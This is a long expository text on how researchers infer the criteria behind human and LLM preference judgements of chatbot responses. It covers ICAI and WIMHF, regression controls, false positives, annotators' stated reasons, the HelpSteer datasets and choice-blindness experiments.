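With the original labels, GPT-4o scored 18.5 points above guessing when it had the list, but it did slightly better without it, by an average of fewer than three pairs out of 65. Comparing the list only with guessing would therefore overstate how much it helped. The principles may be accurate but redundant because GPT-4o already followed similar ones, or they may be irrelevant and GPT-4o mostly ignored them. Results on the original labels don't show which.

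Reversed labels mostly contradict the judge's own preferences, so GPT-4o alone gets only 27% right, and a list has to overcome those preferences to raise the score. The recovered lists raised it by almost 40 points, and by 28 points in the larger experiment, which had 324 training pairs and 324 test pairs. The labels clearly mattered, because the score on the 65 reversed pairs was only 41% when Findeis and colleagues skipped the steps that test principles against the labels and picked principles at random instead.

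The variation in scores across seeds understates the real uncertainty. GPT-4o's unaided accuracy on the original labels had a standard deviation of 1.2 points across seeds, but fresh random samples of 65 pairs would give a standard deviation of about 5. The variation may be low because the test sets shared many pairs. The added uncertainty is too small to matter for a gain of 28 or 40 points, but it would matter for the four-point loss on the original labels.

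More seriously, the list could raise the score even if none of its principles were accurate. A judge that always picked the response it liked less would score 72.3% on the reversed labels, more than the 66.4% it achieved with the list. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few principles opposed to an LLM's preferences may bring out an "opposite persona", which then chooses the worse response even in pairs the principles don't cover. The reversed labels therefore show that a list can convey the general direction of the annotators' preferences. To show that its particular criteria matter, the list should outscore a one-line instruction to choose the worse response.

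Datasets on which the judge's preferences are right for some pairs and wrong for others make a better test, because neither following nor reversing them is enough. Findeis and colleagues expect most practical uses to fall between their two extremes. In a further experiment, they recovered lists from 100 helpful or harmless pairs in HH-RLHF and tested them on 1,000 others. GPT-4o-mini did better with a list than without one when the list came from the same kind of data. Swapping the lists between the two kinds of data is a useful control, because a list that improves predictions everywhere may only be prompting the judge to examine the responses more closely.

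### Does the list work with another judge?

When the same LLM writes and applies a list, a phrase may work only because of how that model reads it. Findeis and colleagues therefore gave two Anthropic models the list that scored best on the training pairs among those GPT-4o had generated from reversed labels. The list raised Claude 3 Opus's score on the test pairs from 24% to 59%, and Claude 3 Haiku's from 37% to 60%. GPT-4o reached 70% with the same list. Most of the information therefore seems to be in the words, though some of it depends on which model applies the list.

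With GPT-4o's lists, GPT-3.5-Turbo improved only from 36% to 39% on the reversed labels. Other models used such a list successfully, so GPT-3.5-Turbo probably had trouble following rules that contradicted its usual judgments. A researcher who had tested only that judge might have rejected the list.

Transfer doesn't rule out a simple reversal, because models from different companies share many preferences. Inverting Opus's unaided answers would have scored about 76%, above the 59% it scored with the list. Transfer of individual principles is a stricter test. Clifford and colleagues had six models, including newer ones such as GPT-5.4-mini, apply the same ICAI principles to the same pairs. When two models both considered a principle relevant, they agreed 73% of the time on which response it favoured. Models agreed with themselves about 81% of the time, so differences in how they read the same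 words explain only part of the disagreement.

### Rules for combining criteria

Even a list of the right criteria can predict choices badly if the rule for combining them is wrong. Suppose annotators always choose the more accurate response, and use friendliness and formatting only to settle ties. Suppose also that the two responses in each pair differ on all three criteria, and that each criterion is equally likely to favour either response, independently of the others. Accuracy then determines every choice. But if a researcher predicts choices by a majority vote of the three criteria, friendliness and formatting will both favour the less accurate response in a quarter of the pairs, so the predictions will be correct for 75% of pairs instead of 100%.

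Clifford and colleagues tested several rules on AlpacaEval, Chatbot Arena and PRISM, using lists of 30 principles. With ordinary ICAI principles, an LLM judge got 64.5% of the held-out labels right on average and a majority vote got 60.7%. The two methods agreed on only 73.4% of pairs. Exactly one of them is right whenever they disagree, so the judge alone was right on about 15% of all pairs and the majority vote alone on about 11%. The judge may have combined the principles more sensibly, or its own preferences may have helped, as they did on AlpacaEval. With the refined principles from ICAI+, the two methods were nearly equally accurate, at 65.5% for the judge and 64.6% for the majority vote, but they still disagreed on more than a fifth of pairs.

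A regression can learn that accuracy matters more than friendliness, but it still assumes that the effects of the criteria add up. *Learning What Evaluators Value* (Kitch and Shah, 2026) examines what happens when they don't. It uses ratings, in which people score an item on several criteria and then overall. In one simulation, the overall score depends only on the lower of two weighted criterion scores, as when a clear answer is useless because it is wrong. Kitch and Shah compare linear regression with a more flexible method that mainly assumes that a higher score on a criterion never lowers the overall score. With 50 ratings, linear regression's average error is about 1.2 times the flexible method's. With 1,000 ratings, it is over 13 times as large, because the flexible method keeps improving after linear regression stops.

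Fitting the wrong rule can also distort how much each criterion seems to matter. Kitch and Shah prove that linear regression can give two criteria different weights even when they matter equally. For example, suppose an answer scores 1 if it is both accurate and clear, and 0 otherwise. A dataset has 50 answers that are both, 40 that are only accurate and 10 that are only clear. The best-fitting formula a × accurate + b × clear gives accuracy a weight of 0.17 and clarity a weight of 0.69. Clarity appears four times as important only because the dataset has more answers that are accurate but unclear than answers that are clear but inaccurate.

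People seem to use rules of this kind. Kitch and Shah cite a study in which 10 of the 20 participants used thresholds or other nonlinear rules when deciding how to prioritise patients for kidney transplants. In practice, though, a linear rule may predict almost as well as a better one. On Tripadvisor hotel reviews, Kitch and Shah's method reduced the avoidable part of the error by up to 69% compared with linear regression, but this gain was modest relative to the noise in the ratings. A linear rule that predicts well may still give a misleading picture of what people care about.

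Marks such as "A is clearer" don't record how clear each response is, so they can be too little to predict which response annotators choose. Suppose each response has accuracy and clarity scores from 1 to 5, and annotators choose the response whose lower score is higher. If A scores 5 for accuracy and 2 for clarity, and B scores 3 for both, they choose B. If A's clarity is 4 and B's is 5, and accuracy is unchanged, they choose A. A is more accurate and B is clearer in both pairs, so the marks are identical and no rule for combining them can predict both choices. A researcher who suspects a threshold should score each response separately.

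Weights can also differ between people. On Community Alignment, using paragraphs instead of bulleted lists counts against a response overall, but Movva and colleagues estimate that 18% of annotators prefer paragraphs. They fitted one set of weights to annotators who had labelled few pairs, then adjusted the weight of this feature for each of the more prolific annotators, using up to 16 of that person's conversations. AUC on the same person's remaining conversations rose by up to 1.1%. The criterion stayed the same, so that part of the original shortfall came from giving everyone the same weight.

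## Separating criteria that predict equally well

Two lists of criteria can predict held-out comparisons equally well but explain people's choices differently, because criteria can be correlated. For example, if more complete responses tend to be longer, length could predict the choices of annotators who cared only about completeness.

Breiman (2001), in *Statistical Modeling*, called this problem the Rashomon effect, after the Kurosawa film in which witnesses describe the same events differently. Rudin (2025), in *Leo Breiman, the Rashomon Effect, and the Occam Dilemma*, defines it as the existence of many different but equally good models, so researchers can't tell which one generated the data. Findeis and colleagues concede that ICAI has this problem and that they have no causal evidence for choosing between competing lists. They also warn against drawing strong conclusions from what a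 list leaves out. A list without harmful principles doesn't show that the dataset is free of harmful preferences, because a harmless principle that fits about as well may have replaced a harmful one.

### Hoffman's paramorphic representation

Psychologists met the same problem when they tried to describe how clinicians reach a diagnosis. Hoffman (1960), in *The Paramorphic Representation of Clinical Judgment*, gave judges purely numerical profiles and fitted a weighted sum of the numbers to their ratings. One judge rated the intelligence of 100 people from nine pieces of information. The weighted sum correlated with the ratings at 0.948. The judge's own two sets of ratings of the same profiles, made several days apart, correlated at only 0.876, so the formula had captured nearly everything predictable about the ratings.

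Hoffman nevertheless argued that even perfect prediction would not reveal the judge's mental process. For example, if a judge's ratings always equal X + Y, they also equal √(X² + Y² + 2XY) whenever the sum is positive. No set of ratings could show which calculation the judge performed. Hoffman took the word "paramorphic" from mineralogy, where calcite and aragonite share the formula CaCO₃ but have different crystal structures. Telling them apart requires something other than chemical analysis, such as an optical test.

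Formulas that aren't algebraically identical can also predict almost equally well. One psychologist told an interviewer that he considered some scores in pairs and gave extreme scores more weight. A formula built from his description correlated 0.88 with his ratings of people's sociability, and a plain weighted sum correlated 0.91. Hoffman concluded only that the more complex formula had shown no gain over the weighted sum.

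### Pairs on which two criteria disagree

"More detailed" and "longer" are easier to separate than Hoffman's two formulas, because some responses are detailed but short. In a hypothetical dataset of 1,000 pairs, the two criteria favour the same response in 900 pairs and different responses in the other 100.

| | Pairs | "More detailed" is right | "Longer" is right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Criteria agree | 900 | 540 | 540 |
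| Criteria disagree | 100 | 62 | 38 |
| All pairs | 1,000 | 602 (60.2%) | 578 (57.8%) |

The overall accuracies differ by only 2.4 points, but both criteria were scored on the same 1,000 pairs, so only the 100 pairs on which they disagree can show which predicts better. On those pairs, "more detailed" is right 62% of the time and "longer" 38%. The 95% interval for the first figure is 0.62 ± 1.96 × √(0.62 × 0.38/100), or roughly 52% to 72%. This excludes 50%, so "more detailed" predicts better, though perhaps not by much. If the overall accuracies had come from two separate samples of 1,000 pairs, the margin of error on their difference would be about 4.3 points, and a researcher would call the result a tie.

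ICAI's ranking would not include this comparison. It scores each criterion by its correct votes minus its incorrect votes. "More detailed" scores 204 and "longer" scores 156, so both could make the final list.

A dataset can separate two criteria only if it has enough pairs on which they favour different responses. If annotators really choose the more detailed response in 62% of such pairs, a researcher needs about 135 of them for an 80% chance of ruling out an even split. That takes 1,350 pairs in total if the criteria disagree on one pair in ten, and 13,500 if they disagree on one in a hundred. An even split could mean that annotators care about neither criterion or about both equally. The first explanation becomes less likely if, when the criteria agree, annotators choose the favoured response well over half the time.

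Real data contain similar clues about length. Chatbot Arena users tended to choose "overly lengthy" responses, as the earlier table showed. But Findeis and colleagues found that in the 12.8% of pairs where the redundancy principle applied, the response GPT-4o-mini marked as containing redundant information won only 39.7% of the time. Users therefore seem to like something that comes with length, but probably not repetition.

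### Regression with controls

A regression can make this kind of comparison for many criteria at once. For the invented dataset, with the same +1 and −1 marks as before, it is:

P(A preferred) = sigmoid(w₁ × detail + w₂ × length)

Length has a weight of 0.31, with a margin of error of 0.13, when it is the only criterion in the regression. When detail is included too, the weights for detail (w₁) and length (w₂) add up on the 900 pairs where the criteria agree. The win rate on those pairs is 60%, so w₁ + w₂ = 0.41. On the other 100 pairs, length's weight is subtracted from detail's, and the more detailed response wins 62% of the time, so w₁ − w₂ = 0.49. Detail therefore gets a weight of 0.45, and length falls to −0.04. The margin of error for length also grows to 0.21, because only the 100 disagreeing pairs can separate the effects of length and detail.

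Hoffman illustrated the same logic with a judge who estimates students' intelligence from their school ratings and ignores their fathers' IQs, listed on the same page. The fathers' IQs will still correlate with the estimates, because they correlate with the school ratings. Hoffman showed that if the whole correlation arises in this way, a regression of the estimates on both gives the fathers' IQs a weight of zero.

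Controls can also make an irrelevant criterion look important. In another of Hoffman's examples, one cue has a correlation of 0.40 with the judgements, a second has none, and the two cues correlate at 0.71. The regression gives the second cue a weight of −0.57, and would do so even if the judge had never seen it. The weight is negative because the second cue helps cancel the part of the first that is unrelated to the judgements. Hoffman's remedy was to multiply each weight by the cue's own correlation with the judgements, which reduces the second cue's importance to zero. Researchers should be similarly wary of a criterion that gets a large weight in a regression but has a win rate near 50% on its own.

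To make WIMHF's length-controlled results easier to read, Movva and colleagues convert each feature's coefficient into a win-rate change. They drop pairs on which the feature is zero, fit a regression in which β applies only when response A has more of the property, and calculate:

win-rate change = average of [sigmoid(α + β + γ × length difference) − sigmoid(α + γ × length difference)]

This is the change in A's predicted chance of winning when A, rather than B, has more of the property, with length held constant. The change can sound larger than it is. For Markdown formatting on Chatbot Arena, it is +19 percentage points. Since the order of the responses is random, the response with more formatting wins about 59.5% of the time at equal length, and the other wins 40.5%.

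These figures control only for length, so an effect attributed to one feature can still come from another that occurs with it. Movva and colleagues checked one such case. Chatbot Arena users tended to vote against responses that avoided sexual content (−14 points), but they also voted against refusals (−31 points), which avoid sexual content too. The preference for sexual content persisted when the regression also controlled for refusals. It didn't change when Movva and colleagues removed every pair in which either response was an explicit refusal, 8.8% of the dataset. Removing the pairs is the more convincing check because it doesn't assume that the regression describes the effect of refusals correctly, though it does rely on an LLM to identify the refusals.

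Researchers can also measure how much adding a criterion to all the others improves held-out predictions. In the invented dataset, adding "more detailed" to "longer" raises accuracy from 57.8% to 60.2%. Adding "longer" to "more detailed" changes no predictions, because detail has the larger weight and decides every pair. A small gain shows that a criterion is redundant, but it may still be real. If two criteria agreed on every pair, adding one to the other would not improve predictions, even if annotators cared about both.

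In the comparison between WIMHF and ICAI, both methods had fewer significant criteria once the criteria shared a regression. On Community Alignment, ICAI's count fell from five to one. On PKU-SafeRLHF, WIMHF's count fell from eight to four, while all eight of ICAI's remained significant. WIMHF's features for that dataset include "fulfills a harmful request instead of refusing" and "fulfills a harmful or unethical request instead of refusing". When criteria overlap this much, small differences in how an LLM applies the phrases may determine which criteria stay significant.

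### False positives from many candidates

Some criteria predict the labels only by chance. If a researcher tests 400 useless candidate criteria at the 5% level, an average of 400 × 0.05 = 20 will pass, about ten in each direction.

The Bonferroni correction would lower the threshold to 0.05/400, or 0.000125. A criterion that applied to all 1,000 pairs would then need an accuracy of about 56% instead of 53%. One that applied to only 100 would need 69% instead of 60%, so the correction could discard real but uncommon preferences. An alternative is to retest the survivors on new pairs, where only about one of the 20 would pass at the 5% level. Findeis and colleagues did something similar in their study of possible biases. They tested 400 principles on 1,000 pairs, picked out by hand those that looked like biases, and tested these on more than 13,000 pairs. Retesting makes chance a much less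 likely explanation for the stronger results, but because they chose the principles by hand, the results don't show how common biases are among all 400.

Neither remedy separates criteria that occur together. "Longer" would pass the corrected threshold in the invented dataset, with 57.8% on 1,000 pairs, and would probably pass again on new pairs.

Shuffling the labels shows how many false positives a whole method produces. The researcher flips a coin for each pair to decide which response counts as preferred, then repeats every step, from proposing criteria to selecting them. If the method typically returns six "significant" criteria from shuffled labels, a list of ten from the real labels is weak evidence for any one of them. This control differs from ICAI's reversed labels, which preserve all the information about annotators' choices. Accuracy on held-out shuffled pairs should be close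 to 50%, and clearly higher accuracy suggests information has leaked between the training and test data.

To check the LLM's marking, researchers can keep the labels unchanged and ask it to mark an irrelevant criterion, such as which response has an even number of words. An LLM can't easily judge this by reading, so it will often guess. If its guesses match the labels well over 50% of the time, it may be marking the response it rates higher as having whatever property it is asked about. This bias would also inflate the scores of genuine criteria.

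Resampling shows whether a list depends on the particular pairs in the training data. The researcher draws many samples of the same size from the training pairs, with replacement, and recovers a new list from each. In the invented dataset, "more detailed" would beat "longer" in about 99% of samples of 1,000 pairs. With 100 pairs per sample, "longer" would beat "more detailed" in nearly one sample in five. ICAI's lists varied in this way on AlpacaEval with the original labels. Findeis and colleagues report that principles favouring verbose or redundant responses appeared in three of six runs, and one list contained a principle favouring concise responses.

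A criterion can reappear under different wording. Because ICAI chooses at random among similar principles, one run may return "more thorough" and another "more detailed". Researchers can label the same pairs using each phrase and count the two as one criterion if the labels nearly always match. Even a criterion that appears in every sample may only be a proxy for something else, because resampling reproduces the dataset's correlations.

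### When the context changes the preference

A criterion can predict choices reliably for a reason that its wording doesn't convey. On Community Alignment, responses that emphasise sustainability and eco-friendly options win only about a third of the time at equal length (a win-rate change of −34 points). Movva and colleagues doubt that this is because annotators don't care about the environment, partly because 75% of the annotators identify as politically centrist or left-leaning. When the researchers read the pairs, sustainability appeared irrelevant to the prompts. One person asked for elegant outfits for a formal event, and the rejected response recommended renting or thrift shopping. A beginner asked for help building a website, and the rejected response started with the environmental impact of web hosting.

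Other features in the dataset support this explanation. Annotators also tended to reject responses that emphasised community ties (−20 points), technological solutions (−19) or economic framing (−14). They probably did not dislike all of these subjects. The instruction to write responses with diverse values may have led the model to add themes that nobody had asked about.

But irrelevance may not be the whole explanation. The effect of sustainability content varied significantly with annotators' politics and country, and Movva and colleagues' estimates imply that about one annotator in ten favoured it. A better test would label each prompt by whether sustainability is relevant to it, then estimate the effect separately for each group. If the penalty disappeared on relevant prompts, "raises sustainability when the prompt doesn't call for it" would be a more accurate criterion. The difference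 matters for training because a reward model could learn to penalise sustainability even when someone asks about it.

Preferences can also reverse between datasets. Movva and colleagues applied the same description of an informal, expressive tone to five datasets. Reddit and Chatbot Arena users favoured this tone, while PRISM annotators disfavoured it more strongly than any other feature in the comparison. Mixing equal numbers of pairs from two datasets with opposite effects could make tone appear not to matter. People's tastes may differ between the datasets, but so do the prompts. Jokes may suit a casual question on Reddit better than PRISM's conversations about abortion and religion. Comparing prompts on similar subjects across the datasets would help separate these explanations.

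Even on Chatbot Arena, whether users appear to prefer informality depends on the analysis. Findeis and colleagues found that the response that "feels more casual and friendly" won only 43.3% of the time, which suggests that users disfavour informality. They used different wording and a different release of the data, and they did not control for length. If casual responses tend to be shorter, length could explain much of the conflict between the analyses. Adding word count to a regression on their marks would test this.

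### What observational controls cannot remove

Hoffman's judges saw only the numbers he gave them, so he could include every possible cue in his regression. Annotators read whole responses, so a researcher who controls for length, formatting and tone may still have left out accuracy. If detailed responses also tend to be more accurate, the estimated effect of "more detailed" will also reflect accuracy.

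Controls also work badly when the marks contain errors. Suppose annotators ignore length and choose the more detailed response 80% of the time. The more detailed response is also the longer one in 90% of pairs. An LLM identifies the more detailed response correctly in 80% of pairs, and its errors are unrelated to length. When the LLM's mark and the word count favour different responses, the longer response is the more detailed one 69% of the time, because length matches detail more often than the LLM's marks do. The longer response then wins about 62% of these pairs (0.69 × 0.80 + 0.31 × 0.20). A researcher would conclude that length matters more than detail, although the annotators ignored length.

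Adding controls can change the question being tested. More detailed explanations are usually longer, so controlling for length means comparing a detailed response with one that uses as many words on something else, such as repetition. That comparison can be useful, but it doesn't show how annotators would react if a short answer became more detailed and therefore longer.

If two criteria always favour the same response, no regression can separate them, and collecting more pairs of the same kind won't help. Researchers have to create pairs on which the criteria differ, for instance by rewriting a response to make it longer without adding detail.

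## Comparing recovered criteria with annotators' stated reasons

If the longer response in every pair is also the more detailed one, researchers can't tell from the labels which property annotators wanted, but the annotators may be able to say. An annotator who writes "it explained the visa rules" is talking about detail, not length. Researchers can check whether the recovered criteria agree with stated reasons like this one, although people can be wrong about why they chose something.

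### How to run the comparison

The method needs to infer the criteria without seeing the annotators' reasons. If the LLM that proposed the criteria had also read the reasons, overlap between the two would be unsurprising. WIMHF and ICAI use only responses and labels, so researchers can test the criteria against any reasons in the dataset. As with held-out labels, they should finalize the wording of the criteria before starting the comparison.

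Researchers then have to decide what counts as a match. A loose definition requires only that the reason and the criterion concern the same property, while a strict one also requires them to agree on direction. Suppose one criterion is that responses win when they avoid discussing AI, and an annotator writes that she enjoyed a response's discussion of AI. This is a loose match because both concern discussion of AI, but it isn't a strict match because they disagree on direction. The loose definition is enough to test whether annotators paid attention to a property, since annotators with different tastes can care about the same property, but a claim that they prefer the property needs the strict definition.

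An LLM can match annotators' explanations to the recovered criteria, but people should check a sample of its decisions. Suppose an LLM finds a match for 60% of explanations. Two people review 100 of the matches and accept 85, then review 100 of the non-matches and find 10 matches that the LLM missed. The corrected match rate is 0.60 × 0.85 + 0.40 × 0.10, or 55%.

Some matches happen by accident, because a criterion such as "gives concrete advice" fits many explanations, whatever responses the annotator was comparing. To estimate how often this happens, researchers can repeat the matching with the same number of criteria that should not apply to the pair. People need to check a sample of these matches too, without knowing which set each one came from, because the LLM may make more mistakes on them. If checking lowered the accidental match rate from 33% to 23% and the rate for the recovered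 criteria from 60% to 55%, the gap would grow from 27 to 32 points.

Finally, researchers should report both the share of recovered criteria that annotators mention and the share of annotators' reasons that the criteria cover. The first figure can be high even when the criteria omit an important reason. For example, annotators might mention eight of the ten recovered criteria, while their most common reason, accuracy, is not among the ten. Before calculating the second figure, researchers should split explanations that give several reasons. "It was accurate, and the list was easy to follow" gives two reasons, and a criterion about lists covers only the second. Grouping the uncovered reasons shows which criteria the method missed.

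### WIMHF's match with annotators' explanations

Annotators for Community Alignment each picked the best of four responses and, for part of the dataset, explained why. Movva and colleagues tested WIMHF against these explanations, which were not among its inputs. For each of 5,000 random pairs, they gave GPT-5 the annotator's explanation and the phrases describing four features active on that pair, but not the responses. They told it to reject imprecise matches and to ignore direction.

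GPT-5 found at least one match for 60.4% of the explanations. When Movva and colleagues used four random features that were inactive on the pair, it found one for 33.3%. Each rate has a margin of error below 1.5 points, so sampling error can't account for the gap. The rates can be combined in the same way as the agreement figures in Cohen's kappa:

(60.4 − 33.3) / (100 − 33.3) = 41%

This calculation assumes that the active features always match in one group of explanations and match only as often as random features do in the rest. The first group must contain 40.6% of the explanations to give the observed rate (40.6% + 59.4% × 0.333 = 60.4%).

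The 41% figure does not show that WIMHF explains 41% of the choices, because an explanation may mention one active feature among several other reasons, and even that feature may not have affected the choice. The figure also depends on how many features GPT-5 sees at once. If every feature matched independently and equally often, these results would mean that a single active feature matches about 21% of explanations and a single random one about 10%. Showing GPT-5 ten features instead of four would then raise the two match rates to about 90% and 64%, and the adjusted figure to 73%, even though no feature fitted the explanations any better. A fair comparison of two methods therefore requires giving the LLM the same number of criteria from each.

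Inactive features are also an imperfect baseline. The autoencoder sets most features to zero on every pair, including some features on which the responses differ, so some of the matches in the 33.3% may be correct, and the real gap would then be larger than it looks. But active features also tend to concern the subject of the conversation, which could inflate the gap. In a conversation about restaurants, a feature about food is more likely to be active than one about time management, and the annotator is more likely to mention food, whatever the reason for the choice. One match that Movva and colleagues publish links a feature about community to a comment that the response "continues to describe the social nature of the area", which describes the response but doesn't explain why it was better.

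A stricter baseline would keep the subject the same, for example by using features active on two other responses to the same prompt. Another option is to compare active features that predict the labels with active features that don't. Community Alignment is a poor dataset for this comparison because nearly all of its features predict the labels.

Every feature matched between 32 and 866 of the 5,000 explanations. Thirty-two matches can easily be accidental. A feature active on 12% of pairs, the average for this dataset, has about 600 chances to match, so 32 matches would be a rate of about 5%, below the 10% estimated for random features. Some phrases match by accident more often than others, so researchers need a separate baseline for each criterion before they can say that annotators really mention it.

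In 39.6% of cases, the explanation matched none of the four features, but WIMHF's full list may still have included the annotator's reason. For example, one annotator liked a response for bringing up the widest range of content, and GPT-5 found no match with the pair's top feature, which concerned the arts. WIMHF's list for this dataset also includes "emphasizes a broad, multifaceted approach", which might have matched if GPT-5 had checked it. Measuring the coverage of the whole list would require comparing each reason with all 31 phrases and estimating accidental matches for all 31.

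Because GPT-5 ignored direction, the matches also include reasons that go against the overall trend. For example, GPT-5 matched the explanation of an annotator who loved the idea of an alternative lifestyle in a bohemian quarter to the feature "recommends hidden, off-the-beaten-path options". Responses with this feature win less often on Community Alignment (a win-rate change of −7 points). Her explanation suggests that the feature matters to some people, but is evidence against a general dislike of it.

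The three outside researchers who judged whether WIMHF's features were interpretable also rated how helpful they were. At least two of the three considered 41 of the 47 features helpful for understanding what people prefer. This is a much weaker check than matching, and Movva and colleagues describe it as a basic "sniff test". The raters could find a phrase worth exploring without knowing whether it was true. "Prefers accurate answers" would probably be rated helpful for any dataset, including one whose annotators never checked a fact. Mixing in criteria that had failed to predict the labels would show whether the raters could distinguish them from criteria that had succeeded.

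### Datasets that record reasons

Community Alignment's annotators explained their choices after making them. Other datasets also ask for judgements before the choice, when those judgements can still influence it.

In *HelpSteer2-Preference* (Wang, Bukharin and colleagues, 2024), annotators rated each response for helpfulness, correctness, coherence, complexity and verbosity, then said which response was better and by how much, and wrote a justification. The dataset contains 24,698 justifications, averaging about four sentences. About 85% of the original justifications opened with the verdict, and Wang and colleagues excluded the 7.6% that contained no verdict. Annotators therefore usually gave their ratings first, then their choice, then their reasons, although they may not have thought of them in that order.

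These ratings let researchers test criteria without interpreting any prose. If "more concise" is a recovered criterion, they can check whether annotators rated the response an LLM marks as more concise as less verbose. The ratings are less useful as evidence of what caused the choice, because someone who likes a response overall may rate it higher on everything. The helpfulness rating almost restates the choice, since the difference in helpfulness between two responses correlates at 0.90 with the strength and direction of the preference. But when both responses had the same helpfulness score, annotators consistently preferred one of them in 45.5% of cases. The justifications for those pairs are a good place to look for criteria that the ratings miss.

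*HelpSteer3-Preference* (Wang, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) describes a larger dataset of 40,476 pairs, judged by more than 6,400 people. Annotators justify their judgements in 10 to 50 words and must state the verdict in the first sentence. The guidelines also tell them to avoid first-person statements, so someone who just enjoyed a response more has to describe that as a quality of the response. This format hides some of the personal reasons a researcher might want to find.

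Both papers count how often justifications mention each of the five rated attributes, and the results depend heavily on the counting method. The table gives the results as percentages of justifications.

| Attribute | HelpSteer2, keywords (2024 paper) | HelpSteer2, LLM (2024 paper) | HelpSteer2, keywords (2025 paper) | HelpSteer3, keywords (2025 paper) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helpfulness | 11.0 | 77.5 | 39.2 | 16.5 |
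| Correctness | 12.9 | 61.4 | 67.7 | 49.4 |
| Coherence | 3.5 | 30.3 | 66.5 | 49.5 |
| Complexity | 0.6 | 8.0 | 17.1 | 9.2 |
| Verbosity | 4.0 | 23.6 | 46.5 | 31.2 |

The two papers list the same keywords, but their figures for verbosity in HelpSteer2 are 4.0% and 46.5%. The 2024 count covers only one justification per pair, but that seems unlikely to explain such a large difference, so the counting methods probably differed in other ways too. Keywords can also match comments about other criteria. The list for coherence includes "list" and "direct", which an annotator might use when discussing whether a response followed instructions. This may be why the later keyword count for coherence is more than twice the LLM's count.

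Longer justifications can include more reasons. Justifications average 483 characters in HelpSteer2 and 215 in HelpSteer3, and HelpSteer3 has lower keyword rates for every attribute. The rates are lower still in HelpSteer3's multilingual section, where justifications average 144 characters. An annotator who has space for only one sentence will probably give the main reason and leave out the one that decided a close choice, so a criterion that never appears in short explanations may still have affected the choices.

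Guidelines also influence what annotators write. Under HelpSteer3's guidelines, verbosity should usually have no direct effect on an annotator's choice, but annotators could use length to break ties. Nearly a third of the justifications contain a word from the verbosity list. Some words on the list, such as "detailed" and "thorough", may refer to completeness, so the figure doesn't prove that annotators broke the rule. A researcher who counted these justifications as support for "prefers longer responses" would be confusing length with completeness, which the labels don't separate either.

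Annotators discussed stylistic qualities such as friendliness or humour in only 5.9% of their HelpSteer2 justifications, according to an LLM's classification, and discussed whether a response agreed with the user or matched the user's style in 1.4%. Wang and colleagues note that earlier studies found that both kinds of quality substantially influenced judgements. They take the low figures as a sign that their guidelines kept annotators focused on substance. But the figures would be just as low if friendly responses still won more often and annotators either didn't notice or knew they shouldn't admit it. Measuring the effect of friendliness on the choices themselves would help distinguish these explanations.

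### How well people know their own reasons

Nisbett and Wilson argued in 1977 that people have little direct access to the mental processes behind their judgements. Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, recounts one of their experiments, in which people chose among four identical pairs of stockings. People chose the rightmost pair almost four times as often as the leftmost, but nobody mentioned its position. They described differences they believed they had seen, and those reasons must have been wrong because the stockings were the same.

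If Nisbett and Wilson are right, people's explanations of their own behaviour can be guesses based on common ideas of what makes something good. This is a serious problem for the matching test. An annotator may cite clarity because clear answers are supposed to be better, and an LLM may propose "is clear" as a criterion for the same reason. The two would match even if clarity had no effect on the annotator's choice.

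The stockings are an extreme case because there was no real difference for people to report. Two chatbot responses usually differ in many visible ways, so annotators are more likely to name something that affected their choice. But preference data can contain position effects too. HelpSteer2's annotators preferred the second response in 41.6% of pairs and the first in 36.5%. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses, or that annotators favoured whichever response they read last. Annotators influenced by reading order would be unlikely to give it as a reason for their choice.

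Choice blindness is the failure to notice that someone has replaced one's choice with the rejected option. In a 2005 experiment by Johansson and colleagues, people chose between photographs of faces, and the experimenters secretly swapped some of their choices. According to Wu, people noticed only 13% of the swaps at the time, and gave detailed, confident reasons for choices they had not made. In a later study of moral attitudes, people noticed between a third and a half of the changes.

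Wu ran a similar experiment with preference annotation. Fifty people recruited online each judged 20 pairs from HH-RLHF. After some of the choices, a new page showed one response, described as the one they had selected, and asked them to justify their choice. On four of the 20 trials, the page showed the response they had rejected. Participants pointed out only 18 of the 200 swaps, or 9%. One participant chose a response saying that Lucifer's title "morning star" came from the planet Venus. After the swap, the participant praised the other response as specific and accurate, although it said that Lucifer was a planet.

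LLMs, with manual checks, sorted the 200 justifications by where their content came from:

| Content of the justification | Number | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Says that the response is the wrong one | 18 | 9.0% |
| Comes from the response the person had chosen | 69 | 34.5% |
| Comes from the rejected response shown on the page | 42 | 21.0% |
| Too vague to trace to either response | 71 | 35.5% |

The share of swaps that people missed, 91%, doesn't measure how many stated reasons are false. In 62% of the 111 undetected cases with traceable content, the justification referred to the response the person had actually chosen, so many people remembered something about it. In ordinary annotation nobody swaps the responses, so a reason based on what is on the screen would at least describe the right one. But the other 42 justifications show that people can give a specific reason for preferring a response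 they had just rejected. Justifications for unnoticed swaps were also about as long as genuine ones and took about as long to write, so researchers can't identify the reliable reasons by length or writing time.

Some features of the experiment may have made the swaps harder to notice. Participants couldn't see both responses while writing, whereas many annotation tools keep both on the screen. They agreed with HH-RLHF's original labels on only 56.1% of pairs, so they may often have had no strong preference to remember. Some may also have noticed a swap without saying so, and Wu cites a study that measured people's pupils to support this possibility. The 9% figure comes from 50 participants and one dataset, so it may not apply to professional annotators. Vague justifications limit the match rate of even a perfect list of criteria, because a comment like "Good response. I like it" can't match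 any specific criterion.

LLM judges can also defend a choice they did not make. Wu had 15 models choose a response and explain why, then calmly told them that they had preferred the other one. Nine models accepted this at most 1.5% of the time, and the other six between 4.1% and 33%. The models could still see their earlier answers, which made the false statement easy to spot. When Wu had the models first give their choice without reasoning, DeepSeek-R1's rate rose from 1.5% to 51.7%, though six models still caught nearly every false statement. Models were more likely to accept a false statement when their original preference was weak. If an LLM judge supplied the labels, researchers should use reasons it wrote before each label, because reasons written afterwards can't have affected the label. Reasons written beforehand may still omit factors that affected it.

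### Do people know how they weigh criteria?

An annotator may correctly name accuracy and clarity as reasons but be wrong about which matters more. Hoffman's psychologist described his own method, and the formula based on that description predicted his ratings almost as well as the fitted weighted sum did. This is weak evidence that his description was accurate, because very different weights can give similar predictions when criteria are correlated.

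Researchers can test annotators' knowledge of their own weights more directly by asking each person to divide 100 points among the criteria, then using those points as weights to predict that person's held-out choices. They should compare the accuracy of these predictions with that of weights fitted to the person's other choices, to see how much better the predictions could be, and with that of equal weights, to see how much the person's answer added. If the stated weights predict 66% of choices, the fitted weights 68% and equal weights 66%, the annotator's account has added nothing beyond the choice of criteria. The most informative pairs are those on which the stated and equal weights favour different responses.

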